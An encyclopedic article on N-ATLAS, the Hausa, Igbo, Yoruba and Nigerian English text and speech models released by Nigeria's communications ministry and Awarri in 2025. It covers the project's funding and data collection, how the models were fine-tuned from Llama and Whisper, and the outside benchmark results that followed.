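# N-ATLAS: Nigeria's multilingual language model and its 2025 release

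## From the first plans to the announcement in New York, 2024 to September 2025

N-ATLAS, the Nigerian Atlas for Languages and AI at Scale, is a set of AI models for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English. One model reads and writes text, and four others transcribe recorded speech, one for each language. Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy released them with Awarri, a Lagos technology company, on 20 September 2025, seventeen months after the minister first announced the project. The name also covers the government programme behind the models. A second official expansion, "Nigeria – Automatic Transcription and Language Systems", appears in the terms of use on the text model's download page, Awarri's *N-ATLaS-LLM*.

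### Many speakers, little text

Nigerians speak more than 500 languages. Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba together have tens of millions of speakers, but software developers find little text online in these languages to work with. Researchers call such languages "low-resource", however many people speak them. English accounts for about half of all websites, according to Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation. In 2024 Context interviewed Lwasinam Lenham Dilli, a Nigerian computer science student who wanted to train a model in Hausa, his own language, for his final-year project. He needed English sentences with Hausa translations but found no clean data.

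The shortage matters because a large language model learns languages from the text it is trained on. Developers train the model to predict the next token in a large body of text, where a token may be a whole word or a fragment of one. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. After billions of these steps, the model can answer questions, translate and summarise. If very little of the text was in Igbo, few of the adjustments came from Igbo text, and the model's Igbo will be poor.

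Speech recognition, the conversion of recorded speech into written text, has a similar problem. Its developers need recordings of many voices and accents, paired with correct transcripts.

Training a large model from scratch takes a great deal of computing power and money. Awarri used a cheaper method, fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It started from Meta's Llama for text and OpenAI's Whisper for speech. Awarri could do this because both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter the model on their own machines. A licence may still limit what people do with an open-weight model, as the N-ATLAS licence does.

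### The ministry, its agencies and Awarri

'Bosun Tijani, the minister of communications, announced the project and spoke for it throughout. Two public bodies under him took part, the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) and the smaller National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR). NCAIR, which NITDA calls a special purpose vehicle, is a research and development centre in Abuja that opened in November 2020. It hosts the N-ATLAS files on its account on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

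Awarri is the private partner. Silas Adekunle and Eniola Edun founded it in 2019, according to People of Color in Tech's *Meet The Small Startup Behind Nigeria's Multilingual AI Model* (2024), and took its name from a Yoruba word for seeking and finding. Both founders came from outside language technology. Adekunle, a Nigerian-British robotics engineer, had become known for MekaMon, a four-legged gaming robot he worked on at Reach Robotics, and Edun had started the gaming company Gamr Africa, according to BusinessDay. Awarri's first sizeable AI work began in November 2023, with 100 jobs in Ikorodu, Lagos State.

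Accounts differ on which of these bodies built the models. TVC News (2025) credited NCAIR "and partners, including Awarri Technologies". Three weeks before the launch, TechCabal's *Nigeria pushes indigenous languages into AI with homegrown LLM* (2025) described NITDA as the developer, working through NCAIR and with Awarri. Awarri appears to have done the engineering. The project's lead engineer, Sunday Afariogun, worked there, the company built the platform that gathered the speech, and the terms of use name it as "technical maintainer and custodian". Under the same terms, the ministry governs N-ATLAS in collaboration with NCAIR.

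It is unclear what a fourth partner, data.org, contributed. Mastercard and the Rockefeller Foundation set up the non-profit to widen access to data, as CoinGeek (2024) explained. Tijani named it in his first announcement and TechCabal still listed it in September 2025, but Awarri left it out of the acknowledgements on the text model's page.

### April 2024: a launch without a model

From 15 to 18 April 2024 the ministry held a workshop in Abuja, where more than 120 specialists drafted a national AI strategy. Tijani posted the results on X on 19 April, and Akintaro (2024) reported them in *AI workshop* for the business site Nairametrics. They included "the launch of Nigeria's first Multilingual Large Language Model", through a partnership between Awarri, data.org, NITDA and NCAIR.

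No usable model existed yet. Tijani wrote in his post that the partners would train it on five low-resource languages and accented English, with the support of more than 7,000 fellows of a government training scheme. LangEasy, Awarri's website for collecting language data, did open that month. Press reports conflated the website with the model, and Technology Times described LangEasy itself as the country's first multilingual large language model. A week later, USAfrica's *Awarri launches Nigeria's first multilingual large language model* (2024) listed the five languages as Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Ibibio and Pidgin, the English-based lingua franca of much of West Africa.

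Contemporary evidence supports April 2024 as the start of the government's work with Awarri. Tijani's post of 19 April names the company, and by July he was reporting publicly on its progress with the data. A later article, TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people*, says the government formed the partnership in September 2024, but the work had already begun by then. TechCabal's *The FG released an AI model for Nigerian languages* ("FG" is the federal government) also dates the project to April. The two sides may have signed a formal agreement in September, but TechCabal mentions no such document.

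The workshop also led to a promise that a Nigerian company, 21st Century Technologies, would pay for a first set of graphics processors, the chips on which developers train models. Tijani said they would be housed in a data centre in the capital for use by local researchers, startups and government bodies. It is doubtful that Awarri ever used them. Around the time of the release, Afariogun told TechCabal that Nigeria had no data centre capable of large-scale AI training and that the company relied on Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

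### LangEasy and the 3MTT fellows

LangEasy users received an English sentence, translated it into one of the supported languages and read the translation aloud. Each pair of sentences can be used to train a translation model, and each recording, with its text, can be used to train a transcription model. Anyone with a smartphone could take part. Edun set a target of 24,000 hours of audio for the first version, according to Mugglehead's *Nigeria makes waves in the AI space with government-backed startup Awarri*.

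To find enough speakers, Awarri turned to the ministry's 3 Million Technical Talent programme (3MTT), which trains young Nigerians in technical skills such as software development and cybersecurity. The programme took in 30,000 fellows from all 36 states and the capital territory in December 2023 and planned for another 270,000 in its second phase. In July 2024 Tijani wrote that Awarri had grown to 120 staff and had engaged over 500 fellows as data collectors (Akintaro, 2024, *Awarri engages 500 3MTT fellows to build Nigeria's Multilingual AI model*). Candidates had to be fluent in English and in a Nigerian language.

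Five hundred is far short of the 7,000 originally planned, and it is uncertain how far the number rose afterwards. At the start of September 2025, TechCabal still described 7,000 fellows as "expected to contribute", and after the release it reported that "thousands of Nigerians" had recorded voice samples, without giving a count. Awarri's published descriptions of NCAIR's automatic speech recognition models, *Igbo ASR* and *Hausa ASR*, do not give a number of speakers either. Both models were trained on public datasets and LangEasy recordings from all six of Nigeria's geopolitical zones, the customary grouping of its states. Both descriptions give a "training time" of 120 hours, but this more likely refers to computing than to recorded speech, so it is unclear how close the project came to its target of 24,000 hours.

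There is little public information about quality control. TechCabal reported that the recordings were "cleaned, transcribed, and annotated" before training, but did not say who did this work, how many people checked each recording or what criteria they used to reject one.

It is also unclear what the speakers received. Context mentioned volunteers in 2024, but Tijani described the fellows' work as part of the government's effort to create technology jobs, so some contributors may have been paid and others not. While the collection was under way, Michael Michie, co-founder of the startup Everse Technology Africa, spoke to Context about African language projects in general and asked who owns a language and who benefits when a company trains a model on it.

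The money came at least partly from donors. In July 2024 TV360 Nigeria's *FG unveils first AI project with 500 fellows* cited the minister for a figure of $3.5 million "from various partners". TechCabal repeated the sum in September 2025 and named backers including the United Nations Development Programme, UNESCO, Meta, Google and Microsoft. Neither outlet broke the sum down by donor or use, and it is not known how much reached Awarri. Awarri also had its own investors, who remained anonymous. After the launch TechCabal called the details of the government's funding "opaque". Tijani conceded that the project could not rely on donations, but asked where the government would find millions of dollars for it.

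He made that remark on 1 September 2025 at GITEX Nigeria, a technology fair in Abuja. He recalled that when he took office, he was convinced Nigeria needed its own foundation model, a general model on which others could build. He had since struggled with the cost of the expertise and the geopolitics around AI, and now leaned towards a mix of Nigerian development and open-source contributions, with India as one example. He still described the Nigerian model as covering "about five of our languages" and said that data collection had gone well.

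By then the text model had been running for some months. Awarri included a sample conversation in Hausa, dated 11 June 2025, on the model's download page, and the accompanying code takes the date from the computer's clock. In the sample, the model is called AwaGPT.

Three weeks after the fair, version 1 came out with three Nigerian languages and accented English. It left out Pidgin and Ibibio, which had both been on the list since April 2024. It also left out Efik, a south-eastern language closely related to Ibibio, although contributors had recorded speech in it too. The omission of Pidgin is the most surprising, because Afariogun had a strong argument that a voice model would best serve the many Nigerians who speak Pidgin fluently but cannot write it. TechCabal's article about Awarri mentions a Pidgin model as the team's latest release, but the terms of use for version 1 cover only four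 speech models, for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. In those terms, Awarri gave no reason for leaving the other languages out, though it promised a future "expansion to more African languages".

### The launch beside the General Assembly

Tijani announced the release in New York, where the ministry was holding events on the sidelines of the 80th United Nations General Assembly. In a post on X, he called N-ATLAS v1 a first step towards making Africa a leader in shaping AI.

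Press reports disagree by a day on when this happened. TechCabal gives 21 September 2025, while Ashiru, in *Nigeria Debuts N-ATLAS to Center African Voices in AI*, writes that Tijani posted on the Saturday, which was the 20th. X derives the number in a post's address from the moment of posting, and the number in the link that TVC News reproduced corresponds to 21:27 UTC on 20 September, when the date was the same in New York and Nigeria. In its undated press statement, *Nigeria Launches Landmark AI Model Powered by Awarri*, the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy wrote that it had announced the launch "yesterday". If the ministry issued the statement on the 21st, that is consistent with the date of the post, and the statement may be the source of the later date in the press.

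In the statement, the ministry called N-ATLAS an "open-source multilingual large language model" and presented it as a safeguard for the country's 500 languages and a basis for new services in education, health, commerce and government. In his post, Tijani also called it "multimodal", meaning it can handle more than one kind of material, in this case text and sound. He described the release as one of Nigeria's "digital public goods", open to the rest of the continent.

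ThisDay published the fullest version of the announcement, *FMCIDE and Awarri Launch N-ATLAS, Multilingual Open-Source AI Model at UNGA80*, which included statements from the other partners. Adekunle said that every developer could now build "in their own languages and on their own terms", and that Africa was leading the AI revolution. Edun invited developers to innovate "without barriers". Olubunmi Ajala, the national director of NCAIR, called N-ATLAS strategic infrastructure and a model "built for scale, resilience, and global relevance". Awarri told TechCabal that its models were more than 80% accurate across the supported languages, but TechCabal did not report what that figure measured.

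BusinessDay called N-ATLAS "Africa's largest" multilingual, multimodal, open-source language model, in an article otherwise worded much like ThisDay's. The words "Africa's largest" do not appear in the ministry's statement, in the part of Tijani's post that TVC News quoted, or in *N-ATLAS*, NCAIR's page on the release.

Ashiru listed what developers might make with the models: chatbots that explain government services, captions for radio and television, call-centre systems that work with Nigerian accents, and summaries of interviews in local languages. The ministry released only files on Hugging Face, with no app for the public, and Afariogun told TechCabal that the first release was "geared towards developers".

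## What was released: the text model and the speech models

Most of the public information about how Awarri built the five models comes from their model cards, the pages where developers describe how a model was made, how it performed and what its limits are. NCAIR lists no public datasets on its account page, so outsiders cannot inspect the text and recordings used to train the models.

### The text model

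The text model, N-ATLaS-LLM, has 8 billion parameters and the same internal design as the Llama model Awarri started from. It processes text in a standard sequence of steps, with the sizes given on Awarri's card. The model turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, which 32 successive layers then update. In each layer, 32 "attention heads" bring in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" can reflect an earlier mention of a river. A small network then expands each list to 14,336 numbers and compresses it back to 4,096. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

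The vocabulary is the same size as Llama's, so Awarri appears to have added no tokens for Nigerian languages. Llama's tokens suit the languages that dominate its training text, so words in other languages tend to break into more pieces. A Yoruba sentence will usually need more tokens than its English equivalent, which makes it slower to produce.

The model is small enough for a team with modest resources to run. Its weights take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) ran it on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory for *NaijaFacts*, a test of factual knowledge about Nigeria.

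### How Awarri made the training text

Awarri fine-tuned the model on 391,956,264 tokens, a total it also gives as "over 400 million". The tokens came from about 918,000 samples, with 318,000 in English and 200,000 each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, an average of roughly 427 tokens per sample. The large English share probably helped the model keep its existing English, because a model can lose old abilities when developers train it only on new material.

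Awarri describes three sources of text: existing instruction datasets from Hugging Face and other repositories, material translated with Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT models, and synthetic text that a program generated from Nigerian web sources. It names two of those web sources: BBC Pidgin and the English-language newspaper Punch. It does not mention the BBC's Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba services. If it used only the two outlets it names, it must have translated their material too.

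People then corrected translation errors in the samples, made sure each answer still matched its question, and removed toxic, irrelevant or invented content. Awarri does not say how many people did this or what share of the samples they read. Reading all 600,000 samples in the three Nigerian languages at one minute each would take 10,000 hours.

It is also unclear whether the text model was trained on the translations that people wrote for LangEasy. Awarri thanks LangEasy contributors at the end of the card but does not list the site among the text model's data sources.

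With the samples ready, Awarri used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on pairs of instructions and good responses. For each pair, the training program measures how improbable the model finds the right response. In the usual form of the method, this measure, the loss, is

loss = −Σ log p(token *t* | instruction, earlier tokens of the response)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. The loss is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. The program then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Awarri set the initial size of these changes, the learning rate, at 0.00001 and lowered it steadily during training. It used a version of the common AdamW method that saves memory by storing its running records in 8 bits. The card does not include the number of passes through the data, the hardware or the cost.

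### What translated text can teach

Awarri used translation to obtain hundreds of thousands of samples in languages with little usable text online. Such samples can teach a model vocabulary, spelling, sentence structure, and how to answer Igbo requests in Igbo. They can also help it express in Igbo what it has already learned in English.

But a translated dataset contains only what the original contained. If the original has recipes for apple pie and questions about American history, the Hausa version will too. Human and machine translators also tend to keep the word order and turns of phrase of the original, and linguists call the result "translationese". To avoid it, Afolabi and colleagues had native speakers write their test questions directly in the Nigerian languages. Their results suggest that fine-tuning on Nigerian languages did not by itself supply facts about Nigeria.

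The sample conversation Awarri chose for its model card may show the effect, though a single example is weak evidence. A user asks in Hausa what *gwagwarmaya* means. The word ordinarily means "struggle", but the model defines it as a way of learning skills through repetition, work and challenge, which resembles the idea of "productive struggle" in English-language writing about teaching. One sentence closely follows the English pattern "not just about results but also about what you learn", and the answer is a numbered list with bold headings, a common format for English-language chatbots.

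Errors are a further risk, because training treats every response as correct and the model learns to imitate any mistranslation that the checkers miss. The number of errors probably differs by language. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026), a study of machine-made training data for Hausa and Fongbe, a language of Benin, cites earlier evaluations in which large language models wrote Hausa much better than most other African languages. Awarri's sets of 200,000 samples per language may therefore have differed in quality.

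### Why this was not building from scratch

N-ATLAS was more local in its people and many of its recordings than in its computing, for which Awarri relied on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Some coverage gave the impression that the model was made entirely in Nigeria. TechCabal wrote that success would make Nigeria the first African country to have "created AI that truly speaks like its people". A post on the website of the British engineering institution IET described Awarri's multilingual assistant as "trained locally with Nigerian talent and languages".

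A language model built from scratch starts with random weights and has to learn grammar, facts and reasoning from its training text. Meta had already done this work for Llama. According to Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the company trained that version on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 38,000 times as many as Awarri used. Training took 1.46 million hours of processor time, or about 167 years on one high-end chip.

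Awarri adapted Llama 3.1 to languages that Meta did not support. Meta lists eight supported languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. It says that the training text also covered others, and it allows developers to fine-tune the model for them. Awarri was open about its method and names Llama in the first sentence of its model card.

### Llama 3 or Llama 3.1?

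Awarri lists the base model as "Llama-3 8B". Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1, an update available in the same size, that July. Two details on Awarri's model card suggest that it used Llama 3.1.

The maximum number of positions limits how many tokens a model can handle in a single text. Awarri gives 131,072 for N-ATLAS. The configuration of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has the same limit, which Meta rounds to "128k", while that of Llama 3 8B Instruct has a limit of 8,192.

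The other is a header in Awarri's sample conversation, which begins "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and then gives the current date. The wording comes from Meta, which prints the same two lines in its example prompt for Llama 3.1. That model's template inserts them automatically. Awarri's sample code also passes the date to the template under the name the Llama 3.1 template expects. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* includes no such header in the standard prompt format for the original Llama 3.

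Some evidence does point to the original Llama 3. Awarri recommends a context length of 8,092 tokens, which is close to that model's limit of 8,192 and may be a misprint for it. But Awarri could also have recommended this length because it fine-tuned on fairly short texts. Afolabi and colleagues also call the model a Llama 3 fine-tune, though they may have followed the card.

Llama 3.1 is therefore the more likely base. Awarri could have started from Llama 3, raised the position limit and borrowed the newer template, but it would have had little reason to when Llama 3.1 was freely available. "Llama 3" may be a loose name for the whole family. Comparing the released weights with both of Meta's versions could settle the matter, because fine-tuning at a low learning rate usually leaves weights close to their starting values.

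The header's template belongs to the Instruct version, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so Awarri appears to have started from that version. If so, some of N-ATLaS-LLM's advertised features may come from Meta's training. Awarri lists "built-in support for tool integration", the ability to call other programs, but describes no training data for it. On API-Bank, a test of this ability, Meta reports a score of 82.6 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 48.3 for its predecessor.

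### The developers' human ratings

Awarri asked people to rate the model's output out of 5, and the model card contains the results of 2,640 evaluations. Awarri published no standard benchmark scores.

| | English | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1,662 | 140 | 296 | 542 |
| **Average score** | **4.21** | **3.98** | **3.87** | **2.69** |
| Fluency | 4.30 | 4.23 | 3.89 | 2.71 |
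| Coherence | 4.22 | 3.70 | 3.80 | 3.23 |
| Relevance | 4.28 | 3.76 | 3.85 | 2.89 |
| Accuracy | 4.23 | 3.72 | 3.92 | 3.13 |
| Bias/fairness | 3.18 | 1.11 | 4.01 | 2.23 |
| Usefulness | 4.09 | 5.00 | 3.84 | 4.03 |

Yoruba is clearly the weakest by this measure, and Awarri acknowledges "room for improvement", particularly in fluency and relevance. The other results are harder to judge because Awarri does not describe the raters, the prompts or the scoring instructions. Different people presumably rated each language, so the Yoruba group may have been stricter. Nearly two-thirds of the evaluations were in English, which Llama already handled well, and only 140 were in Hausa.

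The published averages are also puzzling. If every rater had scored every quality, each language's average should equal the mean of its six scores. The two nearly match for Igbo, but the Hausa mean is 3.59, well below the published 3.98, and the Yoruba mean is 3.04, well above the published 2.69. The English mean of 4.05 is also below the published average. Leaving out bias brings the English figures into line, but not the Hausa or Yoruba ones. Raters may have skipped some questions or given a separate overall score. The perfect 5.00 for usefulness in Hausa would be less surprising if only a few people had rated it.

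The bias score is the hardest to interpret, because Awarri does not say whether a high number is good. If 5 means "fair", the Hausa score of 1.11 is close to the worst possible. If 5 means "biased", Hausa did very well, but Igbo, at 4.01, did badly. Either way, the raters found a serious problem in one of the languages. Awarri says only that it identified "some bias issues" and plans to work on them.

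The ratings also cannot show how much the fine-tuning helped, because Awarri did not publish ratings of the original Llama on the same prompts. Awarri plans to train later versions further with human feedback, which means adjusting the model based on people's judgments of its answers.

### The four speech models

Awarri built the speech models on Whisper Small, which has 244 million parameters, about 3% as many as the text model. OpenAI's largest Whisper models have about 1.5 billion. Smaller models run on cheaper equipment but generally make more mistakes.

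Whisper converts a recording into a chart of how strong each pitch is from moment to moment. The model's encoder turns the chart into lists of numbers, and its decoder uses them to write the transcript token by token. Whisper takes at most 30 seconds of sound at a time, so a developer has to cut a 20-minute interview into at least 40 pieces.

NCAIR describes the training almost identically in its Igbo and Hausa model cards and in *Nigerian English ASR*. Abolade (2026), in *ÒWE-Voice*, a study of Yoruba proverbs, describes the Yoruba model as also being a Whisper Small fine-tune. NCAIR lists 120 hours of training for each of the Igbo, Hausa and English models. If these are hours of audio rather than computing time, and the Yoruba model had as many, the four models would have used 480 hours, or 2% of the 24,000-hour target.

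NCAIR does not name the public datasets that Awarri used alongside the LangEasy recordings. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) identifies the training data as WAXAL, a collection of 11,000 hours of speech in 21 African languages, but the three cards do not support this. The claim could not be true of the text model, which Awarri trained on written instructions.

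Whisper's decoder receives a marker for the language it should write, but OpenAI provided none for Igbo. NCAIR does not explain how Awarri dealt with this. In *Whisper Small — Igbo*, a separate project, the Hugging Face user theelvace describes using the Yoruba marker instead.

The usual measure of a speech model is its word error rate:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

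An error rate of 20% means one error for every five words spoken, and the rate can exceed 100% if the model adds many words. The rate for theelvace's Igbo model was 62.45% on a public test set, which shows how hard the task can be for a model of this size. NCAIR gives no error rate for its own Igbo, Hausa or English models. It calls the first two "state-of-the-art" and credits the English model with a "significant improvement over general English models", without a figure or a named competitor. These cards therefore contain no published test to support Awarri's claim to TechCabal of more than 80% accuracy. Abolade and other outside researchers later measured error rates.

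NCAIR says the speech models' accuracy may vary between dialects and falls when the recording is noisy. The models also do worse when speakers mix a Nigerian language with English, as many Nigerians do in everyday conversation, and they were trained on few recordings of children. For specialised subjects, NCAIR recommends further fine-tuning on 10 to 20 hours of good recordings. It advises against using the Hausa and Igbo models for legal or medical work without human oversight.

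Yoruba poses its own difficulty because pitch distinguishes words. Abolade explains that writers mark high and low tones with accents and usually leave the middle tone unmarked. *Ọkọ* means "husband", *ọkọ́* "hoe" and *ọkọ̀* "vehicle", so a model that recognizes the consonants and vowels correctly can still write the wrong word.

### "Multimodal", and the missing Pidgin

N-ATLAS uses separate models for text and speech, although Tijani and BusinessDay called it "multimodal", a term that usually describes a single model. N-ATLaS-LLM accepts only text, and the speech models only transcribe. To answer a spoken question, a developer has to run a speech model first and pass its transcript to the text model. The interview summaries that Ashiru suggested as a use would need the same two steps.

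This arrangement lets developers replace or improve each part separately, but transcription errors carry over to the text model. If the Yoruba speech model transcribes "vehicle" as "hoe", the text model can't check the recording and may answer as if the question were about farming. The release doesn't include a text-to-speech model, so a telephone service that talks back to callers would need one from elsewhere.

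Nigerian Pidgin is not a listed language for any of the five models, but some people have assumed that N-ATLAS supports it. Paul Ferguson included Pidgin among the model's languages when he offered Awarri his company's rating service in a post on the model's page, *Native-speaker eval data for N-ATLAS in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, and Pidgin*. The mention of BBC Pidgin as a source may have added to the confusion. N-ATLAS may well give sensible answers to questions in Pidgin, because much of Pidgin's vocabulary comes from English, but Awarri reports no Pidgin training samples or ratings.

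## What outside tests found, November 2025 to November 2026

Awarri published no ratings of the original Llama, so Seun Ajayi published the first measure of what Awarri's fine-tuning had changed, in a Hugging Face community article on 6 November 2025. Two studies followed in 2026, one of the Yoruba speech model and one of the text model's knowledge of Nigeria.

### Gains over Llama 3

Ajayi's *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025) tested N-ATLaS-LLM and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and English parts of AfroBench-LITE. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) offers this set of seven datasets in 14 African languages as a cheaper alternative to the full benchmark.

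In most tasks, the model chooses from a list of answers. The testing program records the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the mathematics task, the model writes out a solution and the program extracts the final number. The scores below are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no worked examples. Each cell gives Llama's score, then N-ATLaS-LLM's, in per cent.

| Task (score from guessing) | Yoruba | Igbo | Hausa | English |
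|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news text (14) | 23.7 → 64.9 | 37.2 → 69.1 | 41.5 → 71.8 | 74.1 → 82.9 |
| Purpose of a user's request (2.5) | 13.6 → 25.8 | 18.6 → 28.7 | 18.2 → 39.2 | 70.3 → 62.6 |
| Reading comprehension (25) | 22.9 → 35.8 | 23.0 → 36.5 | 23.2 → 43.7 | 30.8 → 68.4 |
| Mathematics (about 0) | 20.0 → 31.2 | 21.0 → 24.6 | 25.1 → 34.2 | 66.5 → 60.9 |
| Inference between sentences (33) | 36.6 → 39.4 | 37.8 → 39.6 | 37.8 → 41.7 | 45.9 → 49.7 |
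| General knowledge (25) | 29.3 → 33.5 | 28.5 → 33.7 | 27.6 → 34.3 | 41.0 → 52.0 |
| **Average** | **24.4 → 38.4** | **27.7 → 38.7** | **28.9 → 44.1** | **54.8 → 62.8** |

The largest gains in the Nigerian languages came in topic classification, where a model can often succeed by recognizing a few key words. The inference task requires closer reading because the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. N-ATLaS-LLM gained two to four points on this task and finished only six to eight points above guessing. Its general-knowledge scores were about nine points above guessing.

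The averages leave out translation, which Ajayi scored with chrF, a measure of how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human reference. If *P* is the share of the model's sequences that occur in the reference, and *R* the share of the reference's sequences that the model reproduced, the usual formula is

chrF = 100 × 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

A translation identical to the reference scores 100. For translation from English, the score rose from 12.3 to 27.2 for Yoruba, from 17.5 to 40.6 for Igbo and from 26.0 to 49.6 for Hausa. For translation into English, it rose from 22.9 to 38.9 for Yoruba, from 26.6 to 45.4 for Igbo and from 31.2 to 51.0 for Hausa.

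Yoruba may come last partly because of its tone marks. The chrF metric counts a vowel without its tone mark as a different character, and in the sample Yoruba translation that Ajayi printed, N-ATLaS-LLM marks tones in the first sentence but omits most of them afterwards. But Awarri's raters also gave Yoruba the lowest scores, so spelling is unlikely to be the only reason.

The printed samples show a large improvement in fluency. Asked to translate a short quotation into Yoruba and Hausa, Llama repeated one phrase over and over, while N-ATLaS-LLM wrote coherent sentences. Its accuracy was less certain. In the quotation, a speaker named Danius reports receiving "very friendly replies" to some messages. When N-ATLaS-LLM translated the quotation from Yoruba into English, it wrote that the authorities "confirmed that I am not registered". Ajayi thought this kept the core meaning, which seems generous.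 In the Igbo version, the model dropped the negative from "we are doing nothing".

### Faults in the test questions

Some of the errors were caused by the test itself. One mathematics problem asks how far James runs in a week. In the English version, he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, so the answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. The Hausa version says only that he runs three times a week and covers 60 metres each time. N-ATLaS-LLM multiplied 3 by 60 and answered 180 metres, which is correct for the Hausa question, but Ajayi counted it as an error.

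The Igbo version keeps both threes, but the model misread three sprints a week as three sprints a day, multiplied by seven days and got 1,260 metres. In Yoruba it got 540 metres.

The Danius quotation has a similar fault. It ends "that is certainly enough" in English but "this is not enough" in Hausa. N-ATLaS-LLM translated the Hausa ending faithfully, so it would have lost marks when scored against the English reference. Two examples are too few to show how common such faults are. They probably lower the better model's score more, because a model that cannot read the Hausa would fail the question anyway.

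### Llama's implausible scores

The weakest part of Ajayi's comparison is the baseline, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It is a competent English model, yet it scored 30.8% on English reading comprehension, where guessing gives 25%, and 27.0% with five worked examples in the prompt. Five examples lowered its score on classifying English requests from 70.3% to 5.0%. With examples, N-ATLaS-LLM improved in every language, to averages of 47.9% in Yoruba, 49.3% in Igbo, 54.6% in Hausa and 72.1% in English.

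Ajayi inferred that fine-tuning had made the model better at learning from examples, reasoning that a faulty test would have made N-ATLaS-LLM fail too. But a test's format can suit one model and not another. Formatting alone raised N-ATLaS-LLM's score on the same English reading comprehension questions from 33.4% to 68.4% when Ajayi added the chat template, the markers that frame a prompt as a conversation.

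Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores in *AfriqueLLM* for a close relative of Ajayi's baseline, the plain Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training. Given five examples on the same two English tasks, it scored 87.6% on reading comprehension and 83.2% on requests. A fault in Ajayi's set-up is therefore a likelier explanation for the collapse in Llama's scores than an inability to use examples.

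Leaving out reading comprehension affects the English results most. The average English gain falls from eight points to two, and N-ATLaS-LLM did worse than Llama in two of the remaining five tasks. The gains in the Nigerian languages barely change, at 14.3 points in Yoruba, 10.5 in Igbo and 14.2 in Hausa.

### Against Llama 3.1 and a larger training effort

Ajayi may also have chosen the wrong version of Llama, since the technical details on Awarri's model card point to Llama 3.1. Yu and colleagues report scores for that version and measure what far more training can achieve. They adapted several open models to 20 African languages by continued pre-training, in which a model keeps learning to predict the next token in ordinary text instead of learning from instructions and answers.

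They used about 26 billion tokens, some 66 times Awarri's 392 million. Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba each accounted for slightly more than a billion. The team had collected only 258 million Yoruba tokens, so it repeated them about four times to reach a billion. Awarri's 200,000 Yoruba samples would total roughly 85 million tokens if they were of average length. These comparisons are approximate because models divide text into tokens differently.

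Ajayi ran five of the same tasks as Yu and colleagues, and both used five examples in the prompt. The table gives the average score over those five tasks, in per cent. It excludes mathematics, because the number of examples differed between the two studies, and translation, because the measures differed.

| Model | Yoruba | Igbo | Hausa | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0 | 46.3 | 49.5 | 74.0 |
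| N-ATLaS-LLM | 50.4 | 53.0 | 57.5 | 71.6 |
| AfriqueLlama-8B | 49.8 | 50.7 | 53.5 | 65.4 |
| AfriqueQwen-8B | 57.8 | 58.2 | 64.2 | 78.4 |

N-ATLaS-LLM leads Llama 3.1 by 12 points in Yoruba, seven in Igbo and eight in Hausa, but trails it by about two points in English. In Ajayi's few-shot averages, it led Llama 3 by 24 to 29 points in every language. The smaller leads are probably closer to what Awarri's training achieved, but the comparison is imperfect. N-ATLaS-LLM had instruction training and a chat template, while the other three models had neither, and the two teams may have worded their prompts differently.

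AfriqueLlama-8B is Llama 3.1 after the additional 26 billion tokens. N-ATLaS-LLM equals or slightly beats it, which is surprising because Awarri used much less text. Instruction training may explain this, because answering multiple-choice questions resembles the material Awarri trained on. Which model scores higher also depends on the task. AfriqueLlama-8B was better at classifying requests in Yoruba (73.4% to 57.4%) but worse at identifying topics (61.9% to 74.1%).

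Some test questions, or close variants, may also have been in the public datasets that Awarri collected from Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot check this without the training text.

AfriqueQwen-8B had the same kind of additional training but started from Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It leads N-ATLaS-LLM by five to seven points in each Nigerian language. Before the additional training, Qwen 3 scored lower than Llama 3.1 in African languages but higher in English and mathematics. Yu and colleagues concluded that the starting model's general ability mattered more than its prior familiarity with the languages. A different starting model might therefore have helped Awarri as much as more data would have.

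### Yoruba proverbs and the speech model

In March 2026 Abolade tested the Yoruba speech model on proverbs. Most came from an existing text collection, and 70 came from interviews with elders and young speakers in Lagos and Ogun states. Twelve linguistics students at the University of Lagos read 5,000 proverbs aloud in a quiet studio, producing six hours of audio. Abolade used a quarter of the recordings, 1,250 proverbs, to compare the model with MMS, a Meta speech model that covers 1,162 languages.

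| | Word error rate | Tone error rate |
|---|---|---|
| N-ATLAS Yoruba model | 72.45% | 27.83% |
| Meta's MMS | 95.42% | 66.75% |

To measure the tone error rate, Abolade extracted the sequence of high, middle and low tones from each transcript and compared it with the sequence in the correct text. He does not give a formula, but the rate is presumably the number of errors per tone, as the word error rate is the number of errors per word.

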